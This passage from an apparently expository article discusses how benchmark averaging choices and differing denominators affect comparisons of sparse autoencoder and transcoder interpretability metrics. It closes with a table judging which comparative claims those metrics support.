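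They recommended the geometric mean, which is 1 in both cases. Changing the reference can't affect its ranking, because for results $x_i$ and reference results $r_i$,

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{r_i}\right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left(\prod_i x_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i r_i\right)^{1/n}},$$

and the denominator is the same for every method.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong" as a measure of total running time. In one example from Fleming and Wallace, a processor was the slowest of three by average time and the fastest by geometric mean. Smith advised adding up the times first and then dividing by the reference. In the SAE example, the added losses total 0.50 nats for P and 0.40 for Q, so Q is better by this method whichever design is the reference.

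Smith is right when the results share a unit and their total matters. The geometric mean is useful when each result has its own arbitrary unit, as loss recovered does at different sites. If we take the geometric mean of the shortfalls from 100%, changing the baseline multiplies every design's result by the same factor, so it can't reverse the ranking, as it can with ordinary averages. But halving a tiny shortfall lowers the geometric mean as much as halving a large one, and a single shortfall of zero makes the mean zero.

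### Three fractions that remain unexplained

Claims about how much of a network remains unexplained can also have different denominators. Shi and colleagues compare figures from reports by Templeton and colleagues (2024), Ameisen and colleagues (2025) and Lindsey and colleagues (2025). Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts MLP outputs instead of reconstructing activations. They traced paths of influence from input to output and counted a path as unexplained if it passed through the transcoder's errors.

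| Report | Model | What 100% means | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance of the activations at a middle layer | At most 35% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | An 18-layer model | Paths from input to output, weighted by strength | 39% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts the researchers tried | About 75% |

The last figure is the researchers' own estimate of how often their method failed to give satisfying insight. These numbers can't be converted into one another. An SAE could explain 65% of the variance and still miss everything that affects the output. A researcher could also understand a prompt well even though a third of the influence passed through errors.

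The path score also distorts trends the way exact-match accuracy does, because one error makes a whole path count as unexplained. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 37% of path influence came through error-free paths, compared with 61% for the cross-layer design. The average path also shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If steps were independent, error-free rates of 0.764 and 0.807 per step would roughly reproduce these scores ($0.764^{3.7} \approx 0.37$ and $0.807^{2.3} \approx 0.61$), so shorter paths and a small improvement per step could together account for the whole gain. A second score in the same report, which counts single connections instead of whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

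### Which comparisons the scores support

In this table, a statement is licensed if its truth doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, baseline or metric. Every comparison also needs a difference larger than the benchmark's noise.

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "SAE A has higher loss recovered than SAE B at this site" | Licensed | Both have the same baseline, so any ablation that raises the loss gives the same order |
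| "SAEs recover more of the loss at layer 6 than at layer 20" | Licensed if there is a reason for the choice of ablation | Each layer has its own unit, and another ablation can reverse the order |
| "SAEs explain more variance at layer 6 than at layer 20" | Licensed if the tokens and preprocessing match | A few very long activations can dominate the variance |
| "The squared error is lower at layer 6, so the SAE is better there" | Not licensed | Squared error grows with the square of the activations' length |
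| "Layer 6 responds more than layer 20 to an equally strong push" | Licensed if the unit of strength is stated | Fractions of the norm and multiples of a natural difference can disagree |
| "Layers 3 and 4 are more alike than layers 7 and 8" | Licensed for a named similarity index | Indices ignore different changes to the activations |
| "Model A predicts text better than model B" | Licensed in bits per byte on the same text | Tokens differ between models, but bytes don't |
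| "With this SAE, the model is as good as one trained with 10% of the compute" | Licensed for average loss and a stated training curve | Equal loss doesn't mean equal abilities, and the percentage depends on the curve |
| "One neuron matters less in the larger model, so the concept is less concentrated there" | Not licensed | One neuron is a smaller share of a larger model, and others may replace it |
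| "Performance stayed at chance up to this size" | Licensed if the test is large enough to detect small gains | A flat stretch stays flat under any increasing transformation |
| "Accuracy jumped, so the ability appeared suddenly" | Not licensed | An all-or-nothing metric can turn steady progress into a jump |
| "Design P is better than design Q on average over sites" | Licensed if the results share a unit, or for geometric means of ratios | Arithmetic means of ratios can change order with the reference |
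| "One method leaves 35% unexplained and another 39%, so the first explains more" | Licensed if both percentages have the same denominator | Variance, paths and prompts are different quantities |
| "SAE A is twice as interpretable as SAE B" | Not licensed | Nobody has established a unit or a zero for interpretability |
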